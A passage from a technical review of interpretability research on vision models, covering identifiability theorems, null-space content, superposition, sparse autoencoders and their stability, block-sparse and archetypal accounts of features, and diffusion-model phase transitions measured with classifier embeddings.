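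If the embedding has at least *n*′ dimensions, it equals *Az* + ν(*z*). The matrix *A* captures all the combinations that affect the labels. The term ν(*z*) lies entirely in directions that the readout multiplies by zero, so it never changes a prediction and can be any continuous function of the factors.

If the embedding has fewer than *n*′ dimensions, the best encoder is generally nonlinear. Suppose that two factors matter and the embedding has one dimension. A linear encoder might output their sum, giving (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same embedding although their class probabilities differ. A nonlinear encoder can't avoid all such errors, but it can reduce their effect on the predicted probabilities. Zhou and Klindt tested this with *n*′ = 8 and embeddings of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 dimensions. Below 8 dimensions, a nonlinear encoder always matched the true probabilities better than a linear one. At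 8 and 10, both matched them almost perfectly.

For ordinary classifiers, the number of classes limits *n*′. Only differences between scores matter, so 1,000 classes can depend on at most 999 combinations. Inception-v3's 2,048 dimensions are always enough for these, but a vision transformer's 768 may not be. CLIP's captions act as an open-ended list of classes, so its *n*′ has no such limit and could exceed the number of dimensions in its embedding.

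In Inception-v3, more than half of the embedding dimensions can hold information that the labels don't constrain at all. A factor unrelated to the labels, such as camera angle or film grain, might have a clean direction there, a tangled representation, or no representation at all. The theory doesn't predict which, so it offers little support for applying the embedding definition to such factors.

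### Two routes to single factors

Linear recovery still leaves the factors mixed. Zhou and Klindt also prove that two sets of extra conditions can separate them.

Under one set of conditions, each unit represents a single factor. The factors must be non-negative and follow an exponential distribution within each class, so that small values are more common than large ones. The embedding must also be non-negative, have as many dimensions as there are factors, and keep the average square of its entries as small as possible. The total variation within classes is held fixed, because otherwise the network could reduce that average by shrinking the whole embedding.

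Keeping energy low separates non-negative factors because mixing them in one unit always raises the unit's mean. Suppose there are two independent factors, each with a mean and variance of 1. A unit that represents one of them has an energy of 2, the variance plus the square of the mean. A unit that adds 0.71 of each has the same variance, but its mean is 1.41, so its energy is 3. Energy is therefore lowest when each unit represents one factor. If the factors could be negative, their means might cancel, and mixing would no longer raise the energy.

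Zhou and Klindt trained networks on five such factors and 100 classes. They scored each network by matching every factor to its own unit and averaging the correlations. Without weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, only three of ten networks reached an average of 0.90 within a million updates. With enough weight decay, all ten did, and the median was 0.987. The sign of the factors mattered a great deal, and the average fell to 0.049 when they made half of the values negative at random. Forcing the embedding to be non-negative mattered less than the proof suggests, since networks trained with weight decay but without that restriction still scored 0.968.

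This might help explain why single neurons match named concepts better than random directions do, as Bau and colleagues found. But they studied an intermediate layer, and the proof covers only the layer before the readout. The proof also requires the embedding to have exactly *n*′ dimensions, which is impossible for a network with 2,048 dimensions and 1,000 classes.

The other set of conditions allows more factors than dimensions, as in superposition, but requires that only a few factors are present in any picture. Suppose three factors have the writing directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and a picture has the embedding (3, 4). The picture could contain 3 units of the first factor and 4 of the second, or 5 units of the third alone. If no picture contains more than one factor, only the second option is possible. A search for the sparsest explanation can therefore recover all three factors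 from two numbers, although no linear readout can. Zhou and Klindt prove that the same holds for a trained classifier if no two sparse lists of factors have the same effect on the labels.

One test of this used 16 factors and an embedding of eight numbers. A sparse search given the writing directions recovered the factors almost perfectly, while a linear fit accounted for only about half of their variation. In a real network, however, the writing directions are unknown. When the method had to learn them too, the average correlation with the true factors was about 0.86 for pictures with one active factor, and it dropped noticeably with two or three. Sparse autoencoders, which learn to rewrite embeddings as sums of a few directions, face this harder problem. The theorem shows that the answer is unique once the directions are known, but it does not guarantee that an autoencoder will learn those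 directions.

### Tests on trained networks and macaque neurons

The true factors behind natural photographs are unknown, so Zhou and Klindt tested an indirect prediction. If two systems each isolate true factors in single units, a unit with a clear meaning in one should have a close counterpart in the other. They measured clarity with an automated interpretability score and closeness by each unit's highest correlation with any unit in the other system.

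In VGG-19, ResNet-50, a vision transformer and a DINOv2 model, clearer units tended to have closer counterparts in the other models. This held in all twelve comparisons (each model against each of the others) on the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. The pattern was weaker in three small language models, GPT-2, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama, tested on 100,000 common words.

The biological data came from two macaques that had viewed 3,200 pictures. The recorded neurons were in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. The correlation between clarity and closeness of match was 0.158 for one animal (110 neurons) and 0.135 for the other (58 neurons). Neither was statistically significant.

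The results for vision models fit the theory but have other possible explanations. A unit that responds to something common and conspicuous, such as grass, would probably score well on clarity and be easy to match, whether or not grass is a true factor. DINOv2 learns without labels, so its agreement with the other models can't be due to label training alone. Zhou and Klindt urge caution because of the gap between their idealised model and real systems.

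### What lies in the directions that the readout ignores

The term ν(*z*) could in principle be noise. *Make it SING* (Yadid, Levi and colleagues, 2026) examined what it contains in real classifiers by studying the null space of the readout, the directions that affect no class score.

Their method splits an embedding into a part inside the null space and a part outside it, and then deletes the part inside. The class scores stay the same. To find out what has changed, the researchers translate the embedding before and after the deletion into CLIP's space, where they can compare it with text. The translator is a linear map that they fitted to pairs of embeddings of the same pictures. Two angles then summarise the change:

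- The image score is the angle between the two translated embeddings, and measures any change in content.
- The attribute score is the change in the angle to a text such as "an image of a porcupine", and measures change related to the class.

Yadid and colleagues argue that a good classifier should ignore many changes to a picture, such as a new background, but none that are relevant to its class, so the image score should be large compared with the attribute score. Of five ImageNet models, DinoViT, a vision transformer first trained without labels, had the best ratio, and a ResNeXt-101 had the worst. DinoViT's attribute scores were mostly below 1 degree. ResNet-50's scores varied widely between classes, and porcupines and sports cars were among the classes with the most class-related content in the null space. In example pictures in the supplement to *Make it SING*, changes with attribute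 scores under about 3 degrees and image scores under about 10 degrees are barely visible.

The models' null spaces differ in size, which weakens the comparison between them. DinoViT's embedding has 1,024 numbers, so with 1,000 classes its null space may have as few as 24 dimensions. ResNet-50's null space has at least 1,048. Deleting the null part therefore removes much less from DinoViT, which could account for some of its low attribute scores. Dividing one score by the other only partly corrects for this.

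Yadid and colleagues also tried adding content instead of deleting it. They moved embeddings of sports cars towards the text "an image of a jellyfish", using only directions in the null space, until the image score reached 40 degrees. The angle to the jellyfish text changed by about 12 degrees in ResNet-50 and EfficientNet, 11 in ResNeXt-101, 9 in a BiT ResNet and 5 in DinoViT. When they fed altered ResNet-50 embeddings to an image generator, the pictures visibly shifted towards camels, starfish or jellyfish, although ResNet-50's scores for the original classes did not change.

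There may be no photograph with the altered embedding, so the generated pictures do not show that a photograph of a jellyfish could get the scores of a sports car. The translator learned from embeddings of real pictures, so it is extrapolating when it translates any others. Even on real pictures, its output has an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the true CLIP embedding, an angle of about 27 degrees. Much of that error should cancel when the researchers compare translations of two similar embeddings, but probably less cancels after a large shift.

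The simpler deletion test is better evidence, and it shows that the null space of a real classifier contains recognisable content. This is encouraging for the embedding definition because directions can be meaningful even where the labels don't constrain them, which fits the recovery of position in dSprites. But the identifiability theorems can't explain this, so something else about the network or its training must be responsible. These directions also don't help explain how the network classifies pictures, because the readout never uses them.

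### Natural images and true factors

Real photographs depart from the assumptions in several ways. The theorems require that a picture determine its factors, but the pixels don't show an object hidden behind a wall. Classes are also rarely equally common, though Zhou and Klindt point out that unequal frequencies only add a constant to each score. Pose is harder to handle because an object turned by 359 degrees looks almost the same as one turned by 1 degree, so the angle can't increase steadily along a single direction. Reizinger and colleagues left out factors that wrap around like this when they tested DisLib.

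The linear result also depends heavily on both papers' assumption that the log-odds between classes are linear in the factors. The proofs transfer this linearity to the embedding. If the log-odds of horse over pony rise in proportion to the animal's height, they can't also rise in proportion to its volume, which grows roughly with the cube of height. Height and volume describe the same pictures equally well, but under the theorem only height has a direction. With different labels it might have been volume, so which factor counts as "true" depends partly on the labels.

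Natural images also may not have a single correct set of factors. Zhou and Klindt consider this the largest gap in their account, at least for sparse factors, and suspect that neither data nor theory can close it.

A true factor does not have to be a human-realisable concept. The noise pattern of a camera's sensor helps produce every photograph the camera takes, but few people could recognise it by eye or describe it so that others agreed. Conversely, people can often agree that a room looks cosy, although cosiness probably depends on many factors in a nonlinear way. The factors that affect labels chosen by people may be more likely to be familiar properties, because they are the ones that separate human categories. But the factor that best separates two dog breeds could be a combination of ear shape, coat and typical background that nobody has a word for.

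## Whether a single direction is the right unit

Even where training makes latent factors readable, the identifiability theorems mostly don't specify which directions to read. Researchers often look for these directions with sparse autoencoders, which learn a long list of directions from the embeddings. But two runs of the same method can produce quite different lists, and several recent papers argue that a single direction in embedding space is the wrong thing to look for.

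### Three features in two dimensions

Small networks can learn to use superposition, storing more features than they have dimensions, as Elhage and colleagues showed. Suppose an embedding of two numbers has to record three things, each along a direction 120 degrees from the other two:

- cat faces: (0.5, 0.87)
- car fronts: (0.5, −0.87)
- grass: (−1, 0)

A picture with one unit of cat face and nothing else has the embedding (0.5, 0.87). Its dot product with the cat direction is 1, which is correct. But its dot product with the car direction is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, and with the grass direction it is also −0.5, although the picture contains neither. Researchers call these false readings interference. If the next step is a ReLU, it removes the interference, and the readings become 1, 0 and 0.

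Overlap between feature directions does more harm when features appear together. A cat face next to a car front gives the embedding (1, 0), so the readings for cat and car are 0.5 each, half of what they should be. Adding one unit of grass gives (0, 0), the same as an empty picture.

Superposition therefore works best when features are rare. If each of the three appears independently in 5% of pictures, about 95% of the pictures that contain any of them contain only one. If each appears in half of all pictures, that share falls to 43%. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained to compress five features into two numbers and recover them. When the features were always present, the networks stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions.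 At 90%, they stored all five in a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions.

Interference is much weaker in large spaces because the number of directions that can be nearly perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The example also shows why a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. The first neuron (the first coordinate) is 0.5 for both a cat face and a car front. Someone who looked only at this neuron would find a "cat or car" detector, much like neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, even though the second neuron tells the two apart. Rotating the space would not solve the problem, because three features cannot each have their own neuron when there are only two neurons.

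### How a sparse autoencoder chooses directions

If each picture contains only a few of the stored features, a few directions should be enough to rebuild its embedding. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for a dictionary of directions that makes this possible across a large collection of embeddings. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, describe several versions. The one called TopK works like this:

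1. The encoder multiplies the embedding by a matrix and adds a constant to each result, which gives one value for every direction in the dictionary.
2. The sparsity rule keeps the *k* largest values and sets the others to zero.
3. The decoder multiplies each remaining value by its dictionary direction, a vector of length 1, and adds up the results. The sum is the reconstruction.
4. The loss is the squared distance between the embedding and its reconstruction. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to make the average loss small.

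Other versions change the sparsity rule. A "vanilla" SAE penalises the total size of the values, and a JumpReLU SAE sets values below a learned cut-off to zero.

Suppose the dictionary holds the cat, car and grass directions, the encoder takes the dot product of the embedding with each, and *k* is 1. Two units of cat face give the embedding (1, 1.73) and the values 2, −1 and −1. The SAE keeps only the 2 and rebuilds the embedding exactly. Adding one unit of car front changes the embedding to (1.5, 0.87) and the values to 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The SAE now keeps 1.5 units of cat face, and its squared error is 0.75. Raising *k* to 2 would not help, because interference has reduced the value for the car front to zero.

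An SAE gives each feature a reading direction, from the encoder's weights, and a writing direction, from the dictionary. Its feature values differ slightly from those in the embedding definition, because a feature outside the top *k* has a value of exactly zero.

An SAE mainly adds a rule for choosing among infinitely many directions. Under the embedding definition, the mixture "cat+car" is a feature like any other. An SAE would include that direction only if it helped reconstruct many embeddings, for example because cats and cars often appeared together.

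Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, applied the method to DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. Their SAE uses eight of its dictionary's 32,000 directions for each patch, and its reconstructions account for more than 88% of the variation in the embeddings. Some directions respond to the outlines of objects, and others to shadows or perspective lines. For rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important directions is active on patches *outside* the animal, but stops responding when the researchers remove the animal from the picture. They call such directions "Elsewhere" concepts. A heat map of one would highlight the background, which could easily mislead someone about what the direction detects.

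The analyst still has to choose *k*, the training pictures and the size of the dictionary, and size can matter a great deal. Fel, Lubana and colleagues took each class of an ImageNet vision transformer and found the dictionary direction closest to that class's row in the readout. The average cosine similarity was 0.13 for a TopK dictionary of 512 directions and 0.29 for one of 32,000. For ConvNeXt, another classifier, it stayed at about 0.17 whatever the size. They treat a low score as a warning that a dictionary may miss what the classifier uses. However, the test compares writing directions with reading directions, which can differ even when both are correct.

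### Different runs, different dictionaries

Training an SAE with a different random seed can produce a different dictionary. To measure this, Fel and colleagues pair each direction in one dictionary with a direction in the other, choosing the pairs that give the highest average cosine similarity. They call this average the stability. Identical dictionaries score 1, and two random dictionaries of about 2,000 directions in DINOv2's 768 dimensions would score about 0.1.

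The table shows results for DINOv2 over four runs that differed only in their seeds. Convex NMF is an older method that builds its directions from averages of data points.

| Method | Stability | Share of variation reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla SAE | 0.71 | 84% |
| TopK SAE | 0.54 | 90% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.54 | 90% |
| Convex NMF | 0.93 | 55% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.93 | 89% |

Fel and colleagues suggest that a score near 0.5 means roughly half of the concepts reappear in a new run and the rest are new. The average alone can't establish this, since it would be the same if every direction had moved by about 57 degrees. In one of their examples, the second most important direction for "rabbit" in one run had a cosine similarity of 0.58 with its closest match in another. Either way, someone who names a direction from a single run can't assume that it will appear in the next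 one.

Their remedy, the archetypal SAE, requires every dictionary direction to be a weighted average of real embeddings, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Averaging over hundreds of millions of patches would be impractical, so the researchers group the patches into 32,000 clusters and average the cluster centres. A relaxed version lets each direction lie a short distance from such an average. This version is about as stable as convex NMF and reconstructs the embeddings almost as well as a TopK SAE.

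Some of this stability may come from the set-up. The published code keeps the cluster centres fixed and starts each direction at one of them, so runs that share centres start from the same dictionary. It isn't clear how much stability would remain if each run computed its own clusters.

A stable dictionary can be consistently wrong, so the researchers also tested whether the directions matched known objects. They made collages of four objects, such as gems, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and trained dictionaries with exactly one direction per object. They checked how accurately the best direction and threshold could detect each object. With DINOv2 embeddings, the average accuracy was 81% for the TopK SAE and 95% for the archetypal SAE. Always answering "absent" would be right 56% of the time in a set of nine objects and 80% of the time in a set of 20, so 81% is less impressive than it sounds.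 The archetypal SAE's result is better evidence that it finds real structure, at least in simple pictures where the number of objects is known.

### A property that varies in a circle

Even a perfectly stable list of single directions would have trouble representing properties that wrap around, such as orientation. As a curve rotates, its embedding traces a closed loop, so different orientations share the same value along any one direction.

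The simplest loop is a circle, in which a curve at angle θ has the embedding (cos θ, sin θ):

| Orientation | Value along (1, 0) | Value along (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| 300° | 0.5 | −0.87 |

Orientations of 60 and 300 degrees have the same value along the direction (1, 0), and 60 and 120 degrees have the same value along (0, 1). Any other direction in the plane gives the same value for other pairs. The values along (1, 0) and (0, 1) together identify every orientation. Size doesn't need two directions, because an object that keeps growing never returns to its original size.

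An SAE can still cover the circle in pieces. A direction with a cut-off at 0.87 responds only to orientations within about 30 degrees of its own, so six such directions are enough. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) report this pattern for the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Individual neurons and SAE directions each responded to a narrow range of orientations, while a single group of 16 directions, learned with a different method, responded to all orientations.

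The researchers then rotated artificial curves and examined the loop that the group's output traced. A component that repeats every 360 degrees made up 59% of the variation, one that repeats every 180 degrees made up 18%, and one that repeats every 120 degrees made up 12%. Each component needs two dimensions, so these three take up six. The 180-degree component helps explain an older observation that some of the neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned upside down. Almost any loop can be written as a sum of such components, but the concentration in the first three was far from what a random baseline would give.

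This case is a problem for anyone who expects one direction per property, but less of a problem for the embedding definition. Both coordinates of the circle count as features, and a reader can calculate the angle from them, although the definition doesn't group them together. The narrow detectors can also be useful on their own. A neuron in the next layer can pick one out in a single step, as Elhage and colleagues point out for linear features in general. A person can also recognise and describe "a curve that opens upwards" more easily than a position on a six-dimensional loop.

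### Several directions per feature

*Structuring Sparsity* describes a block-sparse featurizer developed at the interpretability company Goodfire. It replaces each direction in an SAE's dictionary with a block of several directions. For every embedding, it computes the values in each block, which can be negative, and the block's size, which is the square root of the sum of the squared values. It then keeps the *k* largest blocks. For example, a block with the values 3 and 4 has a size of 5, so it ranks above one with 4.5 and 0.

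This suits the circle well. The block's size is 1 at every orientation, which shows that a curve is present, and its two values give the angle.

Fel and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data made by adding up points from circles, spheres and other simple shapes. Their featurizers recovered 93 to 97% of the variation in each shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. The researchers built the data to fit the method's assumption, so this result shows that the method works when that assumption is true.

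Researchers compared how many bits each method needs to describe an embedding from DINOv3, where the true features are unknown. Blocks of directions save bits because specifying which blocks are active takes less information than specifying individual directions. Choosing four directions out of twelve takes about 9 bits, since there are 495 possible choices, but if the twelve form six pairs, choosing two pairs takes only about 4 bits, since there are 15. Larger blocks also leave less of the embedding unexplained, but they require more values. When the researchers allowed the reconstruction to miss 20% of the variation, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest description. A loss of that size barely affected classification and segmentation, but it made depth estimation worse.

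They also measured how many dimensions the blocks use. The stable rank of a block is the total variance of its values divided by the variance along its most variable direction. For example, variances of 4, 2 and 1 give a stable rank of 7/4, or 1.75. The average stable rank in DINOv3 levelled off at around three, even when each block had 16 directions available. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a post on the company's site, Fel, Kowal and Byun conclude from the average over 32,000 concepts that most concepts in vision models appear to have two to four dimensions, though they say they would not call this a final answer.

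However, a block can have several dimensions because it contains several one-dimensional features. If striped animals usually stand in grass, a block that holds both stripes and grass takes fewer bits to describe than two separate features, and its stable rank could be close to 2. Training also favors blocks that use spare directions to reduce the error. The stable rank therefore measures the blocks, and is evidence about concepts only if each block holds one concept.

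Tests in which the researchers control the property avoid this problem. Besides the curve experiment, *Structuring Sparsity* includes a test with twelve computer-generated objects under a moving artificial sun. The size of one block followed the amount of sunlight on the object, whatever the object was. This is good evidence that DINOv3 represents lighting separately from objects. But the amount of light is a single quantity, and the researchers tracked it with a single number, so the test doesn't show that lighting needs several dimensions. The curve experiment is much stronger evidence that a property can need several dimensions, though it concerns one property in the early layers of an older network.

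Blocks also have the advantage of producing smoother maps of where concepts appear in a picture. With 64 active blocks, the maps were about five times smoother for blocks of four directions than for single directions. A person may find smoother maps easier to interpret, but a block that merges neighbouring features would also produce a smoother map.

### Regions bounded by archetypes

A direction extends indefinitely, but many concepts seem to have a limit. One animal can look more like a rabbit than another, but this resemblance can't keep increasing forever. *Into the Rabbit Hull* proposes that concepts are bounded regions whose corners are extreme examples, or archetypes. It calls this the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, after Minkowski addition, a way of adding shapes together.

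On this view, archetypes come in groups, such as animals or colours. Each active group contributes a weighted average of its archetypes, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1, and the embedding is the sum of these contributions. Suppose the animal group contains a rabbit at (4, 0) and a fox at (2, 2), and the colour group contains brown at (0, 1) and white at (0, 3). A brown animal halfway between a rabbit and a fox has the embedding (3, 1) + (0, 1) = (3, 2). No combination can have a first coordinate above 4, so an embedding can move only a limited distance in the rabbit direction.

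Part of the motivation for the hypothesis is how vision transformers mix information between patches. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the patches, and the layer adds the outputs of its several heads. Fel and colleagues prove that this always produces a sum of the kind the hypothesis describes. However, the vectors that a head averages change with every picture, so the proof doesn't show that all pictures share a fixed set of archetypes. Transformers also contain other non-linear steps that the proof doesn't cover.

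The observations that led the researchers to the hypothesis come from the 32,000-direction dictionary and from the DINOv2 embeddings themselves:

- Many dictionary directions form tight clusters, where an efficient packing of separate features would spread them out.
- Some pairs point in nearly opposite directions, such as those for white shirts and black shirts.
- Three directions are active across the whole dataset, and they indicate whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the picture. In the last layers, information about position shrinks to a flat, two-dimensional sheet.
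- The patches of a single picture lie on a smooth surface of few dimensions, even after the researchers remove the information about position.

Several of these arrangements are compatible with single directions. The small networks of Elhage and colleagues also stored features in opposite pairs, and tended to do so when the features rarely appeared together, like white and black shirts on the same patch. When features usually appeared together and there were too few dimensions to put them at right angles, those networks placed them side by side, which could produce clusters. Position on a flat sheet is also easy to describe with two directions, one horizontal and one vertical.

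Fel and colleagues also tested the hypothesis more directly by reconstructing each picture's patches as weighted averages of a few archetypes fitted to that picture alone. About ten archetypes were enough to match the SAE's error. This shows that the patches of a picture vary in only a few ways, but not that they fill a region with corners. All weighted averages of ten points lie in a flat space of at most nine dimensions, so the nine best directions for the same picture, measured from its average patch, would reconstruct the patches at least as well. The SAE's task was also harder because it used one dictionary for all pictures.

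In another test, the researchers moved in a straight line between two patches' embeddings and soon found themselves far from any real embedding. Paths through neighbouring embeddings stayed close. The researchers count this in favour of the hypothesis, but it is ambiguous. A sum of regions like these is convex, which means that a straight line between any two points in it stays inside it. The result therefore fits the hypothesis only if different patches use different groups, or if parts of the region are nearly empty. An SAE's account predicts much the same result, since a point halfway between two patches with eight active directions each would usually need more than eight.

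Fel and colleagues describe their findings as evidence compatible with the hypothesis, not proof of it. They prove that, if the hypothesis is true, you generally can't identify the groups of archetypes from the embeddings of one layer. For example, a regular hexagon is the sum of two triangles pointing in opposite directions, but also the sum of three line segments. From the hexagon alone, you couldn't tell whether there were two groups of three archetypes or three groups of two. They suggest that attention weights and earlier layers might settle the question.

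The hypothesis would matter little to someone who only wants to rank pictures, because values along the rabbit direction can still order pictures within the region. It matters more for large values, which may not correspond to any possible picture.

### Directions in another space

In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) still treat features as directions, but look for them in a different space. They object to the usual approach because a property can have a clear direction in a layer even if later layers ignore it. They call such a property spurious and use the word "feature" only for properties that affect the output.

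Their alternative replaces each embedding with a centroid. For a chosen part of the network, the centroid has one entry for each input number, giving the rate at which the sum of the outputs changes as that number increases. For a ReLU acting on two numbers, the centroid is (1, 1) at both (3, 1) and (8, 2), because raising either number raises the sum by the same amount. At (−3, 1), small changes to the first number have no effect, so the centroid is (0, 1). The centroid describes how the network responds near an input, and two very different embeddings can have the same centroid.

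The clearest evidence comes from networks that Walker and colleagues trained to recognise clothing in FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images. They tinted the images with ten colours and varied how closely the colour was tied to the type of clothing. A linear probe could recover the colour from the ordinary activations even when it was random and therefore useless for the task, but could recover it from the centroids only to the extent that it was useful.

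SAEs can also be trained on centroids from the last block of DINOv2. On a small subset of ImageNet, and on a harder set of ten dog breeds, classifiers that used these SAEs' features were more accurate than classifiers that used features from ordinary SAEs. Computing the centroids took 8.7 seconds, compared with 7.8 for the activations.

Another comparison matched directions in DINOv2's dictionary with those in DINOv3's. For many ordinary SAE directions, the best match had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.4, while the centroid directions matched well. Walker and colleagues take the poor matches as a sign of spurious features. But two equally good networks can store the same features along different directions, so a low cosine similarity is weak evidence that a feature is spurious.

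Centroids add no information for the embedding just before the readout. The readout is linear, so its centroid is the sum of its rows, which is the same for every picture. If the zebra row is (1, 0.5) and the horse row is (1, −0.5), the centroid is always (2, 0). Including the softmax makes it (0, 0), because the probabilities always add up to 1. Centroids can differ between pictures only if the chosen part of the network includes an earlier non-linear step.

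A simpler way to check whether the readout uses a feature is to take the dot product of the feature's writing direction with each row of *W*. If the results are all equal, moving along that direction changes no class probability. Whether such a direction should count as a feature depends on the purpose. Researchers explaining why a classifier labelled an image a shirt can leave out colour if it had no effect on the label. But they need a direction that tracks colour if they want to measure it in generated pictures, whether or not the classifier uses it to recognise shirts.

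## Using classifier embeddings to find when a diffusion model settles a feature

Diffusion models, a common kind of image generator, make a picture in many small steps. Most of the content can still change after the early steps, and the last steps only adjust details. To find out when a property becomes fixed, researchers have to measure it in finished pictures. They can compare the pictures' classifier embeddings or sort the pictures into groups that people have named.

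### Adding noise and removing it

Training a diffusion model starts with real pictures. A forward process adds a little random noise to each picture at every step, often for 1,000 steps, until almost nothing but noise is left. The noisy picture at step *t* is

√*a* × picture + √(1 − *a*) × noise

Here *a* falls from 1 to nearly 0 as *t* rises, and each pixel value gets its own noise, drawn from a bell curve. When *a* is 0.64, a pixel with a value of 0.5 and noise of −1 becomes 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2. A neural network learns to estimate the noise in these noisy pictures.

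To generate a picture, the reverse process starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove a little of it at a time. Many versions also add randomness at each step, so one noisy picture can lead to many finished ones. The steps are numbered down from *T* (pure noise) to 0 (the finished picture).

In the forward-backward experiment, researchers add noise to a picture up to some time *t* and then run the reverse process from there. The new picture is almost the same as the original if *t* is small and unrelated to it if *t* equals *T*. A property that survives in nearly every run must still be present in some form in the noisy picture at *t*. Generation from *T* to 0 passes through equally noisy pictures at time *t*, so it has usually settled the property by then.

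Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, ran this experiment with a model that generates ImageNet-style pictures without a label or text prompt. With little noise, a leopard remained a leopard with slightly different eyes. With more noise, it became a wolf with eyes, nose and ears like the leopard's, or a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots. In another series, a car became a sofa with armrests shaped like the car's headlights.

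### Comparing pictures layer by layer

Such examples are striking, but someone who compares pictures by eye has to decide what counts as a surviving feature. Sclocchi and colleagues used a classifier instead. They chose ConvNeXt Base, whose five best guesses for an ImageNet picture include the right class 96.9% of the time, and took these steps:

1. They ran the forward-backward experiment on 10,000 ImageNet pictures, ten from each class, for a range of times *t*.
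2. They passed each original picture and its new version through ConvNeXt, and recorded the output of every hidden layer as well as the class scores.
3. They standardised every value by subtracting its mean over the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures and dividing by its standard deviation.
4. For each layer, they computed the cosine similarity between the standardised outputs for the two pictures.

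Without standardising, values that are large for every picture would dominate the similarity. Suppose two pictures have the embeddings (10, 11) and (11, 10), and the average embedding is (10.5, 10.5). The raw cosine similarity is 0.995, although the pictures differ from the average in opposite ways. Subtracting the average gives (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), which have a similarity of −1.

The early layers changed first, and their similarity fell smoothly as *t* increased. The similarity of the class scores stayed high for longer, then dropped sharply at about half the diffusion time. The curves crossed around this drop, and the early layers became the most similar. Three ResNets of different widths and depths gave the same pattern, so it doesn't depend on the details of ConvNeXt. But all four networks are convolutional classifiers trained on ImageNet labels.

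The drop may look sharper than it is. For each *t*, the plotted value is the peak of the distribution over the 10,000 pictures, which is the most common similarity rather than the average. Suppose the similarity is about 0.9 for pictures that keep their class and about 0.1 for those that lose it. When the share that keeps its class falls from 55% to 45%, the most common value jumps from 0.9 to 0.1, but the average only moves from 0.54 to 0.46. The curve is still good evidence that the class is usually either kept or lost outright, but it is weaker evidence of how much the time of that loss varies between pictures.

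The experiment also compares whole layers, whereas the embedding definition treats each direction as a separate feature. If an original picture has the standardised embedding (1, 1, 1, 1) and its new version has (1, 1, 1, −1), the cosine similarity is 0.5. It would be the same if any one of the other three values had changed sign instead, so the score measures how much the embedding has changed without identifying which feature changed. Sclocchi and colleagues present the layers as a proxy for how images are composed of parts, rather than as a definition of features, and suggest that future work could track the parts themselves with image segmentation.

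### Why the class changes suddenly

Sclocchi and colleagues explain the sudden loss of the class using artificial data from the random hierarchy model. The model starts with a class, replaces it with a pair of symbols, replaces each of those with another pair, and so on. After ten rounds there are 1,024 symbols, which play the role of pixels. One version has 32 different symbols, and each can turn into any of eight pairs, so only 256 of the 1,024 possible pairs are valid.

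Because most pairs are invalid, a damaged symbol can often be corrected from its partner, and this makes the class robust up to a point. Let *p* be the probability that an ideal observer of the noisy data gives to the correct symbol at one level. On average, the probability at the next level up is approximately

(*p*² + 0.007(1 − *p*²)) / (*p*² + 0.25(1 − *p*²))

Starting from 0.5, the formula gives 0.58, then 0.68, then 0.78, so the observer becomes more certain at each level. Starting from 0.2, it gives 0.17, 0.13 and 0.09, and keeps falling towards 1 in 32, the chance of guessing correctly. The threshold between the two outcomes is about 0.29. A little extra noise that moves the starting value below this threshold hardly affects the individual bottom symbols, but after ten levels the observer goes from being nearly certain of the class to knowing almost nothing about it. Above the critical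 amount of noise, some of the bottom symbols survive and become part of a new class, like the leopard's spots on the butterfly.

As a control, the researchers repeated the measurement on data with two classes and no hierarchy. Each class was a Gaussian cloud of points in 1,024 dimensions, and they trained a network to tell the clouds apart. The curve for the network's class scores again dropped at a characteristic time, but the curves for its hidden layers dropped with it and did not cross it. A sudden loss of the class can therefore occur without a hierarchy, so the crossing is the better sign of one.

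But in photographs, the crossing could have a simpler cause. Noise hides fine detail before it hides broad areas of light and colour. If a new picture keeps the old one's colour layout, early layers of a classifier will respond similarly to both, even if no ear or paw from the old picture remains. The two clouds have no spatial layout, so results from them can't rule this out.

Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024) address this problem in *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* by asking which parts of a picture change together. They divided each picture into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and took CLIP's embedding of each patch before and after the experiment. They measured how much a patch had changed by the length of the difference between its two embeddings. They then used the correlations between these lengths to compute the susceptibility, which is roughly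 the size of the blocks that change together. It is 1 if all patches change independently, and 4 if they change in perfectly matched groups of four.

In the hierarchical model, the blocks should be largest when the class is about to change, because a change near the top of the hierarchy affects many symbols at once. In random patterns with a realistic mix of coarse and fine detail but no hierarchy, the blocks keep growing with *t*. The photographs behaved like the hierarchical model. Over 344 starting pictures, with 128 runs each, the susceptibility peaked at about 0.6 to 0.7 of the diffusion time and then fell. The peak came somewhat later than the drop in ConvNeXt's class scores, but the two studies used different diffusion models, and the same fraction of the diffusion time can mean different amounts of noise.

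This is stronger evidence against the simple explanation than the crossing curves are. However, CLIP's patch embeddings may exaggerate the effect, because each one can also reflect the whole image. Near the transition, some runs keep the class and others lose it, and this difference could shift all 49 embeddings together, even for patches whose content has hardly changed.

Favero's doctoral thesis, *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), describes the predicted transition as confirmed in both images and language. The thesis draws on the same research programme, so it doesn't add an independent test.

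### Features as groups of pictures

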